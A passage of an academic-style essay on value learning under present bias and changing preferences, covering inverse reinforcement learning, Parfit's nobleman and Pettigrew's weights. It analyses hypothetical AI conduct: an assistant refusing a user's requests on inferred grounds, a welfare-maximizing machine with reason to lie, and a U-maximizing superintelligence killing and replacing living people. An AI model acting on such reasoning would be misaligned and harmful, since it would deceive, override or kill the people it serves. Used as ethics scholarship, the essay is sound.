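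Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify their values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because one can build them from a description of the behaviour with very little extra code. Reversing both a person's wants and their way of choosing predicts the same behaviour and takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish someone's values from the exact opposite.

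The explanation we would consider sensible is probably longer, since it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include facts like these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, and program length depends on the programming language. The problem of opposite values would remain even if they were wrong.

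They conclude that builders must supply "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. When Ana groans on Saturday morning, her flatmates take the groan to express regret, so they assume she regrets the party. Asking her directly doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because speech is behaviour too, and a listener has to assume that she usually means what she says. That assumption is reasonable but needs some care, since people's answers about their values can change with the order of the questions.

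Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, an approach called resource rationality. Such people rely on habits and rules of thumb and sometimes make mistakes, but they don't reliably choose what they hate. The approach also gives more weight to decisions people made after thinking for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which our biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it equates human goals with evolution's goals.

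Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version doesn't obviously need that equation, but it is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. Its main advantage is that it covers many biases at once, including some that psychologists haven't discovered yet. The theorem means that two builders with the same data can reach different conclusions about what people want, and that collecting more data may not settle their disagreement. But it doesn't make value learning hopeless, just as it doesn't stop Ana's flatmates from understanding her.

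### Present bias

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied people who choose the best plan for their future and later, when free to reconsider, don't follow it. They do this because of how they discount, or give less weight to later costs and benefits. In exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, so something t days away has the weight δᵗ. The relative weight of two dates then depends only on the time between them, so a plan that looks best on Monday will still look best on Friday unless the person learns something new. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites Strotz for a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property.

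The most widely used model of present bias makes one change to exponential discounting. It multiplies the weight of everything after the present by a further factor β, between 0 and 1:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what the person gets now, u₁ is what they get tomorrow, and so on. If β is 1, the person has no present bias. A lower β reduces the weight of all future days compared with today, without changing how those days compare with one another.

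Suppose Ana is thinking of going for a run tomorrow. The run would take 6 units of effort and make her feel 8 units better the day after. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. Today both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the run is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1, and she plans to go. Tomorrow the effort is immediate and only the benefit is still in the future, so the run is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, and she drops the plan even though the effort and the benefit are what she expected.

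Whether someone like Ana foresees this also affects what she does. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an example in which buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising at the next step has a utility of −16, and the benefit at the step after that has a utility of 30. They use hyperbolic discounting, another common model of present bias, which weights the three steps by 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1. Once the person has joined, the weights of exercise and benefit become 1 and 1/2, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

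A resolute person who plans to exercise at a gym does so even when she is tempted to go home. A naive person buys a membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person predicts that she would go home, so she never joins. A machine that assumes people choose what they like would infer that the sophisticated person has no interest in fitness and that the naive person likes paying for a membership she doesn't use.

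### Working backwards from biased choices

A program designed to account for the possibility that people may be biased in this way can look for signs of the bias in their behavior. Evans and colleagues built one that does this for agents walking around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each place has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so donuts can be tempting up close even if the café is better overall. One agent takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut store on the way. Another takes a longer route that avoids the store and reaches the café.

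The program considers many possible agents, which differ in what they like, what they believe, how randomly they act, how strongly they discount and whether they foresee their own lapses. It calculates how probable the observed route would be for each agent, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely agents. The agent that stopped for donuts either acts very randomly or is naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than donuts, or it wouldn't have set out that way, but not by enough to resist them.

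The clearest result came from three trips by one agent, who went to the donut store twice and to the café once, by the long route. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the detour suggested that the agent was avoiding temptation.

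In a survey of 50 people, 54% agreed that the agent preferred the café. That majority is too small to tell us much, since the margin of error was 7 points. In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café on earlier trips gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. But other participants, who hadn't seen any earlier trips and had to write their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

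These experiments test whether the program's inferences match people's, not whether they are correct. Given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, agreement with human judges may be about as much as one can ask for, because a builder needs the assumptions those judges share. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a standard other than human judgement and to use more realistic settings.

Skalse and Abate have since shown that even knowing exactly how someone discounts isn't enough to work out what they would do without the bias. Suppose we know that Ana and Dora both have a β of 0.5, and we watch them turn down a morning run. The run has an immediate downside of 6 and a later benefit of 8 for Ana, and a downside of 3 and a benefit of 2 for Dora. That morning, Ana values it at −6 + 4 = −2 and Dora at −3 + 1 = −2, so the Boltzmann model predicts that they will refuse equally often. But without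 present bias, Ana would gain 2 by running, while Dora would lose 1. A machine designed to encourage only the person who would benefit couldn't identify her from these refusals.

Their theorem covers almost every environment in which people make a series of decisions that eventually ends, and it applies even with unlimited data from that environment. But a different kind of choice could help distinguish Ana from Dora. The day before the run, Ana would sign up and Dora wouldn't, so a machine that also saw whether each signed up could tell them apart, provided that neither likes or dislikes signing up for its own sake.

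In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) extend the method to people who plan only a few steps ahead, with the number of steps varying by situation. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method correctly predicted 65% of actions on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes people plan over the whole task. The two methods inferred consistent reward functions, however, so most of the improvement seems to come from a better account of how people plan rather than of what they want.

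Attention matters too, since a driver who brakes late may not have noticed a cyclist. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to infer what an agent tends to overlook, though the demonstration used artificial agents in recorded traffic scenes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want, such as a new cook who keeps burning the rice. It proves that a machine can learn such a person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person improves, and that no method can guarantee success under others.

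All of this work replaces the assumption that people are rational with a more specific assumption about how they fall short. This is an improvement, but a machine can still misidentify the shortcoming. If it treats the new cook as present-biased, for example, it may conclude that he knows how to make good rice but is unwilling to make the effort.

### How strong the bias is

The β of 0.5 in Ana's example is lower than most estimates. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies. They estimate a β of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias is stronger for effort than for money, and strongest for things people consume. The table applies these averages to Ana's run.

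| β | Value of the run today | Value of the run tomorrow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the example above) | +1.0 | −2.0 | Drops the plan |
| 0.750 (non-monetary rewards) | +1.5 | 0.0 | Could go either way |
| 0.938 (money) | +1.9 | +1.5 | Goes for the run |
| 1 (no bias) | +2.0 | +2.0 | Goes for the run |

With a β of 0.75, someone abandons a plan like this only if the later benefit is less than a third larger than the immediate sacrifice. A bias this size won't hide a strong preference, but it can determine close choices, and a person who uses a phone all day makes many of them.

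In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) gave the same people choices about money and about work, and found very little inconsistency over money but considerably more over work. One likely reason is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, but they can't postpone the unpleasantness of work they are doing now. An AI developer who measured users' present bias with cash payments would therefore underestimate it in most situations where an AI might help them.

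On average, people foresee part of their own inconsistency. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which participants chose to do 14% fewer tasks when the work was for the same day than for a future day. They had predicted a drop of 10%. A machine that treated everyone as fully naive, or everyone as fully sophisticated, would therefore predict the group's choices badly.

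Present bias also depends on the circumstances. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and again when the work was about to start. He found far greater present bias when the consequences of a choice were certain than when they were risky. An average β is therefore a poor guide to how a given person will respond to a particular temptation.

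### What people click on and what they say they want

Many online platforms learn mainly from clicks and similar behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally count engagement at each moment as the reward for that moment. The reward therefore depends entirely on what the user is inclined to do at that moment.

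A platform could measure how much ranking posts by predicted clicks differs from what its users say they want. Suppose it ranked posts this way for one week and chronologically the next, and after each week asked users how glad they were to have seen them. If people clicked more in the first week but were happier with the posts in the second, ranking by clicks would conflict with their stated wishes.

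Such a result wouldn't prove that present bias was the cause. People often click to find out whether something is worth reading, and if an angry headline exaggerates what is in the article, the click rested on a false belief. Stated wishes can also mislead, because people may report the tastes they would like to have, and it takes no effort to say that one wants more serious news. But each kind of evidence can be used to correct the other. There is reason to doubt someone's stated wish for long articles if she never finishes one, and to doubt her clicks if she keeps clicking on posts that she later rates as a waste of time.

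### Which decision the machine should follow

Even a machine that understood someone's biases perfectly would need a rule for what to do when her plan and her choice conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and notes that it is unclear which layer should have authority. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant, for health reasons, to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food.

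Suppose for now that Alice has learned nothing new and her values haven't changed. The meal would give her 5 units of pleasure at once and do 8 units of harm to her health later, and her β is 0.5. When she plans ahead, the meal is worth 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5 to her, so she wants the assistant to refuse to order it. When she is hungry, it is worth 5 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, so she wants the assistant to order it. The assistant could follow the plan she made, follow the choice she makes when hungry, or do only what she would accept at both times.

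The best argument for following the plan is that, in this model, Alice agrees with it at almost every point in time. She would refuse the meal on Monday, on Tuesday and at lunchtime on Friday, and wants it only when it is immediately available. Following the plan also lets people bind themselves in advance, which those who foresee their lapses often want to do. An assistant that always obeys the latest request takes that option away. But an assistant can also give plans too much authority. Alice wasn't hungry when she made this plan and may have underestimated how much she would enjoy the meal, and someone who always followed her plans might put off every pleasure.

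One reason to follow Alice's current choice is that she may know things the assistant doesn't. Her doctor may have told her that the danger has passed, or she may have had a terrible day and decided that one burger is a reasonable comfort. In both cases something relevant has changed, so her choice isn't time-inconsistent, but it would look just like a lapse in the assistant's record. The weakness of this rule is that it rewards whoever can make temptation most immediate. If a delivery company paid to have its offers appear at eleven at night and Alice gave in, the assistant would help her order.

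The assistant could compromise by acting only where Alice's current and earlier preferences agree. This works if it can find a meal that she would enjoy now and would have approved of on Monday, but otherwise the rule offers little guidance. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a machine whose user's preferences change, and found that all of them either risked undesirable influence on the user or were so cautious that in many settings the machine could only do nothing. In Alice's case, doing nothing isn't neutral, because it is what she originally told the assistant to do.

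Critics will call the first rule paternalistic because it lets the assistant refuse an adult's request for dinner. Alice set the restriction herself and can still walk to the restaurant, which weakens the charge. It would be much stronger if she had never given such an instruction and the assistant had inferred from her eating habits that she "really" wanted to be stopped. That inference could easily be wrong, because estimates of present bias are averages over many people, and Skalse and Abate's theorem shows how easily a machine could mistake someone like Dora, who has no wish to run, for someone like Ana. The charge also grows stronger as the machine gains more control over a person's life, since an assistant that managed all of Alice's money could make its refusal impossible to avoid.

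The opposite objection is that an assistant that obeys every request serves a person's impulses at the expense of her plans. Respecting her autonomy surely includes respecting her ability to make and keep plans. The assistant should take an explicit commitment seriously, especially if she said in advance that she expected to ask for an exception. If it has only inferred that she wants to be restrained, it seems better to mention the earlier pattern and then do as she asks.

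A delay can often reduce the conflict. Suppose Alice had agreed that she could lift the ban at any time, but that the change would take effect the next day. Lifting the ban when she is hungry on Friday would not affect that evening's dinner. It would only allow a similar meal on Saturday, which she currently values at −1.5. If Friday's request was merely a lapse, she therefore has no reason to lift the ban. If she had come to think that the harm to her health was only 3, Saturday's meal would be worth 0.5 × (5 − 3) = +1 and she would lift the ban.

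The delay separates a passing temptation from a more settled change without the assistant having to guess her β. However, it favours the plan for one evening and is useless for decisions that can't wait. It also doesn't reveal why she changed her mind. She may have new information, in which case the assistant should follow her later judgement, or she may have come to care less about her health, in which case it is harder to decide whether her later values should overrule her earlier ones.

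## Choosing between a person's earlier and later values

Suppose Alice comes to care less about her health. Unlike someone with present bias, she hasn't lapsed from a plan, and no fact about burgers will settle whether her assistant should follow her old values or her new ones. Changes like this are common. People lose or gain religious faith, and some who lived for their careers at thirty would rather garden at fifty. When neither set of values rests on a mistake, a preference utilitarian can't choose between them by correcting the person's beliefs, and so needs a rule for which set to satisfy or how much weight to give each.

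### The Russian nobleman

Parfit imagined a young Russian with socialist ideals who will one day inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". In middle age he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

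The young man's wife has to decide whether to obey him or his older self, who isn't ill or badly informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses the story to show how someone can regard a possible future self as a different person. It also describes experiments in which people treated moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. The young man's attitude is therefore not eccentric, but experiments about how people think of identity don't show what his wife owes to either man.

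To compare the possible rules, suppose he signs at 25, inherits at 45 and dies at 75. From 25 to 45 he rates giving the land away 10 points above keeping it. At 45 he loses his ideals, and from then on he rates keeping it 10 points above giving it away. Assume for now that a point means the same at every age.

The simplest rule counts only his present preferences, so at 25 it favours giving the land away by 10 points. Its defenders argue that rational choice means pursuing the ends one has now, not ends one has dropped or hasn't yet adopted. But at 50 the same rule favours keeping the land. A machine that followed this rule for his whole life would help him sign the document and later help him escape it.

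Adding up the years gives all times equal weight, much as utilitarians give all people equal weight. Giving the land away scores 20 × 10 = 200 and keeping it scores 30 × 10 = 300, so he should keep it. The answer therefore depends on how long he lives. If he were to die at 60, keeping the land would score only 150, and the peasants would get it. That makes sense if the number of years he spends frustrated is what matters, but the young man didn't think the importance of his ideals depended on how long he held them.

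Giving each self equal weight instead produces a tie at 10 points each, but someone has to decide how many selves there are. If he is a liberal landlord until 60 and a reactionary one afterwards, and wants to keep the land in both periods, those periods could count as two selves against the one earlier self. His preferences don't determine whether he changed once or twice.

### Brandt's objection and Hare's reply

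Brandt, who proposed the test of cognitive psychotherapy, came to think that the whole approach fails because desires change. Maximising the satisfaction of someone's desires over a lifetime makes sense only if there is a definite quantity to maximise, and he argued that there is none when the desires change. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, illustrates the problem with a man who has always wanted rock and roll at his 50th birthday party. A week before the party, his tastes change and he wants easy listening instead. If his past desires count, decades of wanting rock and roll outweigh one week of wanting easy listening, and his friends should play music he no longer wants to hear.

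Counting only present desires doesn't work either. Suppose someone wants to play pushpin, a children's game, but from tomorrow will want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin for life instead of poetry would not benefit him. Switching to informed preferences doesn't help because, as Heathwood points out, a fully informed person can still change his mind about what he wants for its own sake.

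Hare replied in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by distinguishing what someone wants now for now, what she will want later for that later time, and what she wants now for later. He left the last kind out of the sum. The birthday man's decades of wanting rock and roll are all wishes about a later date, so only what he wants on the day counts. Heathwood's similar solution counts a desire as satisfied only if the person wants something and gets it at the same time. Both solutions give a definite sum, which in the second example weighs one day of pushpin against years of poetry.

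In the nobleman's case, this rule ignores the young man's wish to give away his land, because he owns none until he is 45 and the wish is therefore about a later time. Only his preferences from the last thirty years count, and they favor keeping the land by 300 points. The rule would also ignore an old man's wish that he had lived differently at 20, so it isn't biased against the past as such.

Hare's rule seems right about the music but less convincing about the land. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, explains this well with an idea also found in Parfit, that some preferences are conditional on their own persistence. Most people who want rock and roll at a future party want it only if they will still like it then. Ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future, and he wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest.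 The young Russian wants the peasants to have the land whatever he later thinks, which is why he involved his wife.

A preferentist could accept Hare's rule as an account of what is good for the man, since it is hard to believe that his life at 60 goes better because someone fulfilled a wish he gave up long ago. The rule is much less attractive as an instruction to a person or machine he has asked to act for him, because it prevents him from committing himself to anything he might stop believing in.

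Heathwood's preferred theory has an odder consequence. It holds that a person benefits whenever he believes he is getting something he wants at the time, including something he wants for the future. Heathwood accepts that it would be good for the birthday man to spend decades believing he will get rock and roll, and then to get easy listening. By the same reasoning, the best outcome for the Russian is to believe until he is 45 that the peasants will get the land, and then to keep it. That satisfies him at every age, for a total of 20 × 10 + 30 × 10 = 500 points. His wife could bring this about by making a promise she didn't intend to keep. The theory may still be right about welfare, since lying can be wrong for other reasons, but a machine whose only goal was this total would have a reason to lie to him.

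### When the choice determines the values

The Russian changes his mind whatever happens to the land, but in other cases the choice itself causes the change. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he picks. He also imagines someone who would prefer to be single if she married and would prefer to be married if she stayed single. She can't follow the advice to avoid what she will regret, because she will regret either choice.

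A rule that defers to the preferences a person actually ends up with doesn't help. Under that rule, the Oxford life would be best for the philosopher only if he went to Oxford, so he would have to predict his decision before he could use the rule to make it.

Bykvist argues that we should ignore how someone would feel about a life she never leads, a conclusion he had also reached in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). He counts only how strongly she would favour each life while leading it. The table applies this to the Russian at 60, with positive numbers for a life he favours and negative numbers for one he dislikes.

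| | His view of life without the land | His view of life with the land |
|---|---|---|
| If he gave it away | 5 | 15 |
| If he kept it | −6 | 4 |

In both rows he rates life with the land 10 points higher than life without it. But he would rate the life he was leading at 5 if he gave the land away and at only 4 if he kept it, perhaps because running an estate had made him harder to please. Bykvist's rule compares the 5 with the 4 and favours giving the land away, although the older man would prefer life with the land in either case.

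A more extreme example makes that seem less perverse. Suppose one choice would make you hate both the life you chose and the life you didn't, equally, and the other choice would make you love both equally. You would never prefer one life to the other, but you would plainly be better off making the second choice.

Applying the rule requires comparing how strongly two possible versions of a person feel, which ordinary preference rankings don't allow. Bykvist also assumes that people hold each attitude with the same strength throughout their lives. This deliberately sets aside conflicts like the one between the Russian at 25 and at 60, so the table covers only his later years. The rule also gives people a reason to become whoever is easiest to satisfy, which would be worrying if a machine had any influence over who they became.

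### Lives that nobody can preview

All these rules assume that someone can estimate the later preferences. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that this isn't possible for some of the most important decisions. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like, which you couldn't have known beforehand, and also changes you personally, for example by replacing your core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. A woman deciding whether to have one can't work out how much she would value it, because she doesn't know what it would be like and because having the child may change the values she would use to judge it. If Paul is right, she can't make the decision by maximising expected utility.

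Many philosophers think she can know enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about being a parent. Others argue that you can know how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that it would be rational to look into because everyone who does has a good experience, though none of them can describe it.

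Paul answers that people deciding whether to have children do try to picture their future lives, and that an authentic choice requires them to assign the values themselves rather than borrow them from other people's reports. She may be right about how people want to make such choices, but that doesn't show that the later preferences are unknowable or that relying on other parents' reports would be irrational.

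A more practical difficulty is applying statistics about other people to one person. Sarah Moss supposes that 50% of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply take 50% as her own chance. An AI with records of a million parents could divide them into much finer groups than any friend could, but it would still have to determine which group she belonged to, and the records might omit the relevant trait.

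Paul proposes that people base such decisions on whether they want to discover what the new life and the new self would be like. That may help someone curious about parenthood, but it doesn't settle conflicts between earlier and later values, because the desire to discover is itself a present preference. The young Russian, for example, doesn't want to find out what it is like to be a contented landlord.

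### Pettigrew's weights

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is the most systematic attempt to solve both of Paul's problems. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) divides Pettigrew's solution into two parts. When people don't know what their future values will be, Pettigrew treats this like any other uncertainty. He lists the values they might come to have and estimates the probability of each from testimony and statistics. When the values of a person's different selves conflict, he gives each past, present and possible future self a weight and adds up their weighted utilities.

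Most of the rules discussed so far amount to choosing weights. If the weights add up to 1, the Russian's options compare as follows.

| Weight on the younger man | Weight on the older man | Giving minus keeping | Rule that uses these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +10 | Present preferences, at 25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +4 | Favour the present self at 25, but not absolutely |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Equal weight per self |
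| 0.4 | 0.6 | −2 | Equal weight per year |
| 0 | 1 | −10 | Hare's rule, or present preferences at 60 |

Uncertainty can change these results. The young man only suspects that his ideals will fade. Let p be the probability that they do, and suppose that if they don't, he will still favour giving by 10 points when he is old. With equal weight per year, the expected advantage of giving is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (10(1 − p) − 10p) = 10 − 12p, which is positive if p is less than five-sixths. So he should give the land away if he has, say, a one-in-four chance of keeping his ideals, even though the older man gets more weight.

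Pettigrew thinks that rationality alone puts few limits on the weights, but he suggests some reasonable ways to set them. We owe something to past selves whose sacrifices benefit us, and future selves should count for more if they will share more of our memories and beliefs. He also thinks selves should count for more if their values are close to our present ones. These considerations are sensible, but the last could lead the Russian to different decisions at different ages. At 25 he might give his older self a weight of 0.3 and decide to give the land away, while at 60 he might give his younger self a weight of 0.2 and favour keeping the land by 6 points. He could be following Pettigrew's advice both times. A machine that served him throughout his life would have to use his weights from one age or choose weights that didn't depend on his age.

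The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises two criticisms by Paul. One is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people whose votes she has to collect, while someone considering parenthood thinks of the future parent as herself. This criticism has some force, but Parfit's Russian regards his older self as a stranger, so the comparison with other people fits at least some cases.

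Paul also objects that the method requires us to compare the strength of different selves' preferences. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. Pettigrew has proposed a way of putting the selves' utilities on a common scale, but whether it succeeds is an open question. Without a common scale, we can't compare the Russian's 10 points at 25 with his 10 points at 60, just as we couldn't compare Ana's points with Ben's.

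Randell objects to how Pettigrew measures each self's utilities. Pettigrew uses gambles, as in the earlier example of Ana's tea and coffee, which assumes that risk has no value of its own. For mountaineers, risk does have value, because a climb without the danger would be a different and less valuable experience. Randell argues that other transformative choices can be like this, and gives the example of a teacher who is proud of having helped her students when she might easily have become as jaded as her colleagues. If Randell is right, gambles will mismeasure how much some experiences are worth to people. But the objection is to the method of measurement, and someone who found a better method could keep the weights.

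### Telling a change of mind from noise

The Russian announces his change of heart, but a machine that learns from choices usually has only a record that someone answered one way in the past and another way now. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how often people's answers to a moral question change in this way. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients who both needed a kidney and asked which should get the only one available. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes.

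Each session had 60 comparisons. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. The sessions were up to three days apart, and the whole study lasted up to two weeks. The results cover the 404 participants who completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. They also changed their answers more often on cases they found hard, when they considered more features and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't just random noise.

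Fixed preferences could produce much the same pattern, so it doesn't follow that anyone's values changed. In the Boltzmann model with α at 1, a person with fixed preferences will pick the less preferred of two options 20% of the time if the options differ by about 1.4 units of utility, and 6% of the time if they differ by about 2.75. The difference is small in hard cases, so the model predicts more of these choices there.

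The evidence about time is more relevant, because steady noise wouldn't make disagreement grow over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then divided participants into four groups by how stable their answers and models were. Among the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, the importance of the features changed a great deal from session to session. A predictor trained on one session made more errors for this group as time passed, and the increase was clear in three of four tests.

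These people were also harder to predict overall. Error rates for them were 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group when a small neural network learned from each person's own answers, and 5 points higher when a language model, GPT-2, learned from everyone's answers together. Despite its smaller gap, GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately than the personal models did. We can't tell from an error rate why someone is unpredictable, because a person who answers carelessly and a person who is rethinking her principles will both be hard to predict from their earlier answers.

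People whose answers were stable also tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. A hospital that wanted to follow their judgement should prefer their early answers if they were getting tired, but their late ones if they were working out what they really thought. The choices alone fit both explanations. Engineers have methods that give recent choices more weight and others that are robust to noisy answers, but they need to know which explanation is right before picking one.

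The repeated cases allow a partial check. Suppose someone contradicts herself 12% of the time within a single session and 15% of the time between sessions. Her principles probably didn't change mid-session, so the 12% is a rough estimate of noise, and only the other 3 percentage points are good candidates for a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons. That should help, but reasons need checking too, as shown by the men who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

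Two weeks is far too short to observe a change like the Russian's. The study can't show whether the shifts lasted, or how often people's moral views change over decades as they have children, lose parents or fall ill. The participants were also laypeople deciding about imaginary patients, and two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions. A doctor deciding for real patients might be steadier, or might change her mind for much better reasons. Still, if answers shift this much within days, a single round of questions is an unreliable basis for a moral rule, even if a hospital plans to use the rule the following week.

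### Advisers that need an anchor

A personal AI adviser would face the same uncertainty every day. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers advisers that help people live by their own standards instead of a fixed doctrine such as utilitarianism or Stoicism. Such an adviser could "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, but then it may treat real growth as backsliding. It could instead "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she has at the moment, at the risk of accepting every excuse.

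In his example, a lapsed vegetarian asks an adviser whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser keeps one model of the person she is and another of the person she wants to be, and its advice is meant to bring her closer to the person she wants to be. It reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian. She replies that this isn't who she wants to be. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed, or she may still hold the value but disown it because it is inconvenient at dinner.

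Lang proposes that the adviser work this out with her in conversation, which he calls co-reasoning. It might ask what she was thinking when it gave its advice, and whether she has overcome similar difficulties before. The more sudden and unexplained the change, the more explanation it should request before revising its picture of her. It cannot stop her from eating the dish. If she then felt that she had betrayed herself, that would suggest a lapse, while finding the old ideal foreign to her would suggest a real change. Lang admits that such signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape slavery, but his guilt came from the worse of his two sets of values.

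This is a sensible way to treat a sudden reversal, and better than guessing from purchases, but it favours people who are good at explaining themselves. The user only has to show that her values have changed, not defend the new ones, but many people can't say why they stopped believing in something. Lang would have the adviser leave its models unchanged when the evidence is unclear, which in practice means sticking with the user's earlier values.

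Co-reasoning also leaves the Russian's case open. At 50 he would pass the test easily. He can describe how his views developed, he feels no guilt, and he has thought about it for years. A one-day delay, which could separate Alice's craving from a more settled change, would only confirm that he means it. The adviser would conclude that he had really changed and update its models, so his later values would prevail. But his wife already knew that he had changed, and she wanted to know whether the change released her from her promise.

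The right rule probably depends on the kind of preference. If a person wanted something only for as long as the wish lasted, as with the wish for rock and roll, Hare's rule works well and an assistant should follow the later taste. If someone deliberately tried to bind their later self, ignoring the attempt would make such commitments impossible, but giving it absolute authority would let a man's wishes at 25 control his life at 70. An assistant with no better guidance can at least look for something both the earlier and later selves would accept.

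Suppose the Russian can divide the estate, and each self rates his favourite outcome at 10, the outcome he most opposes at 0, and giving away half the land at 7. If each self's ratings are weighted by the years he holds them, giving everything scores 20 × 10 = 200, keeping everything scores 30 × 10 = 300, and giving half scores 50 × 7 = 350. Giving half also scores highest if the two selves have equal weight, by 14 points to 10. But if the younger self regards giving half as a betrayal and rates it at only 2, its score weighted by years falls to 20 × 2 + 30 × 7 = 250, and keeping everything scores highest.

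## Whose preferences count as people are born and die

The Russian can divide his estate between two selves because both will exist whatever he decides. A machine that acts for a whole population can't assume the same of the people it serves, because different people will be alive at different stages of its work, and its decisions may affect which people exist.

In May 2007, a user of Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, asked a simple question. If the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe match, wouldn't it be much easier to change the preferences? The computer engineer Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, turned this question into an argument about which objective to give a superintelligent machine. He considers three. Each is a sum of people's utilities for w, where w is a complete history of the world, and they differ only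 in whose utilities they include:

- U includes everyone who exists at any time in w.
- U′ includes everyone alive when the machine makes its decision.
- U″ includes everyone alive at one fixed date, T₀.

Assume for now that all the utilities are on a common scale.

### Everyone who ever exists

U looks like the natural choice for a utilitarian because it counts people regardless of when they were born. This creates a problem because the machine can affect who exists. Suppose two people are alive. Each rates a good future for themselves at 6 and a future in which the machine kills and replaces them at −20. Their twenty successors would be easy to please, and each would rate the replacement at 5.

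| | Two living people | Twenty successors | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 12 | (never exist) | 12 |
| Replacement | −40 | 100 | 60 |

A machine that maximised U would kill the two people, even though it gives their preferences full weight, and eleven successors would have been enough to make it do so. Harsanyi's average utility gives a better answer, because the good future averages 6 and the replacement only 2.7. But thirty successors who rated the replacement at 8 would raise its average to 6.25, so a machine that maximised the average would still kill the two people if it could make its successors rate the replacement highly enough.

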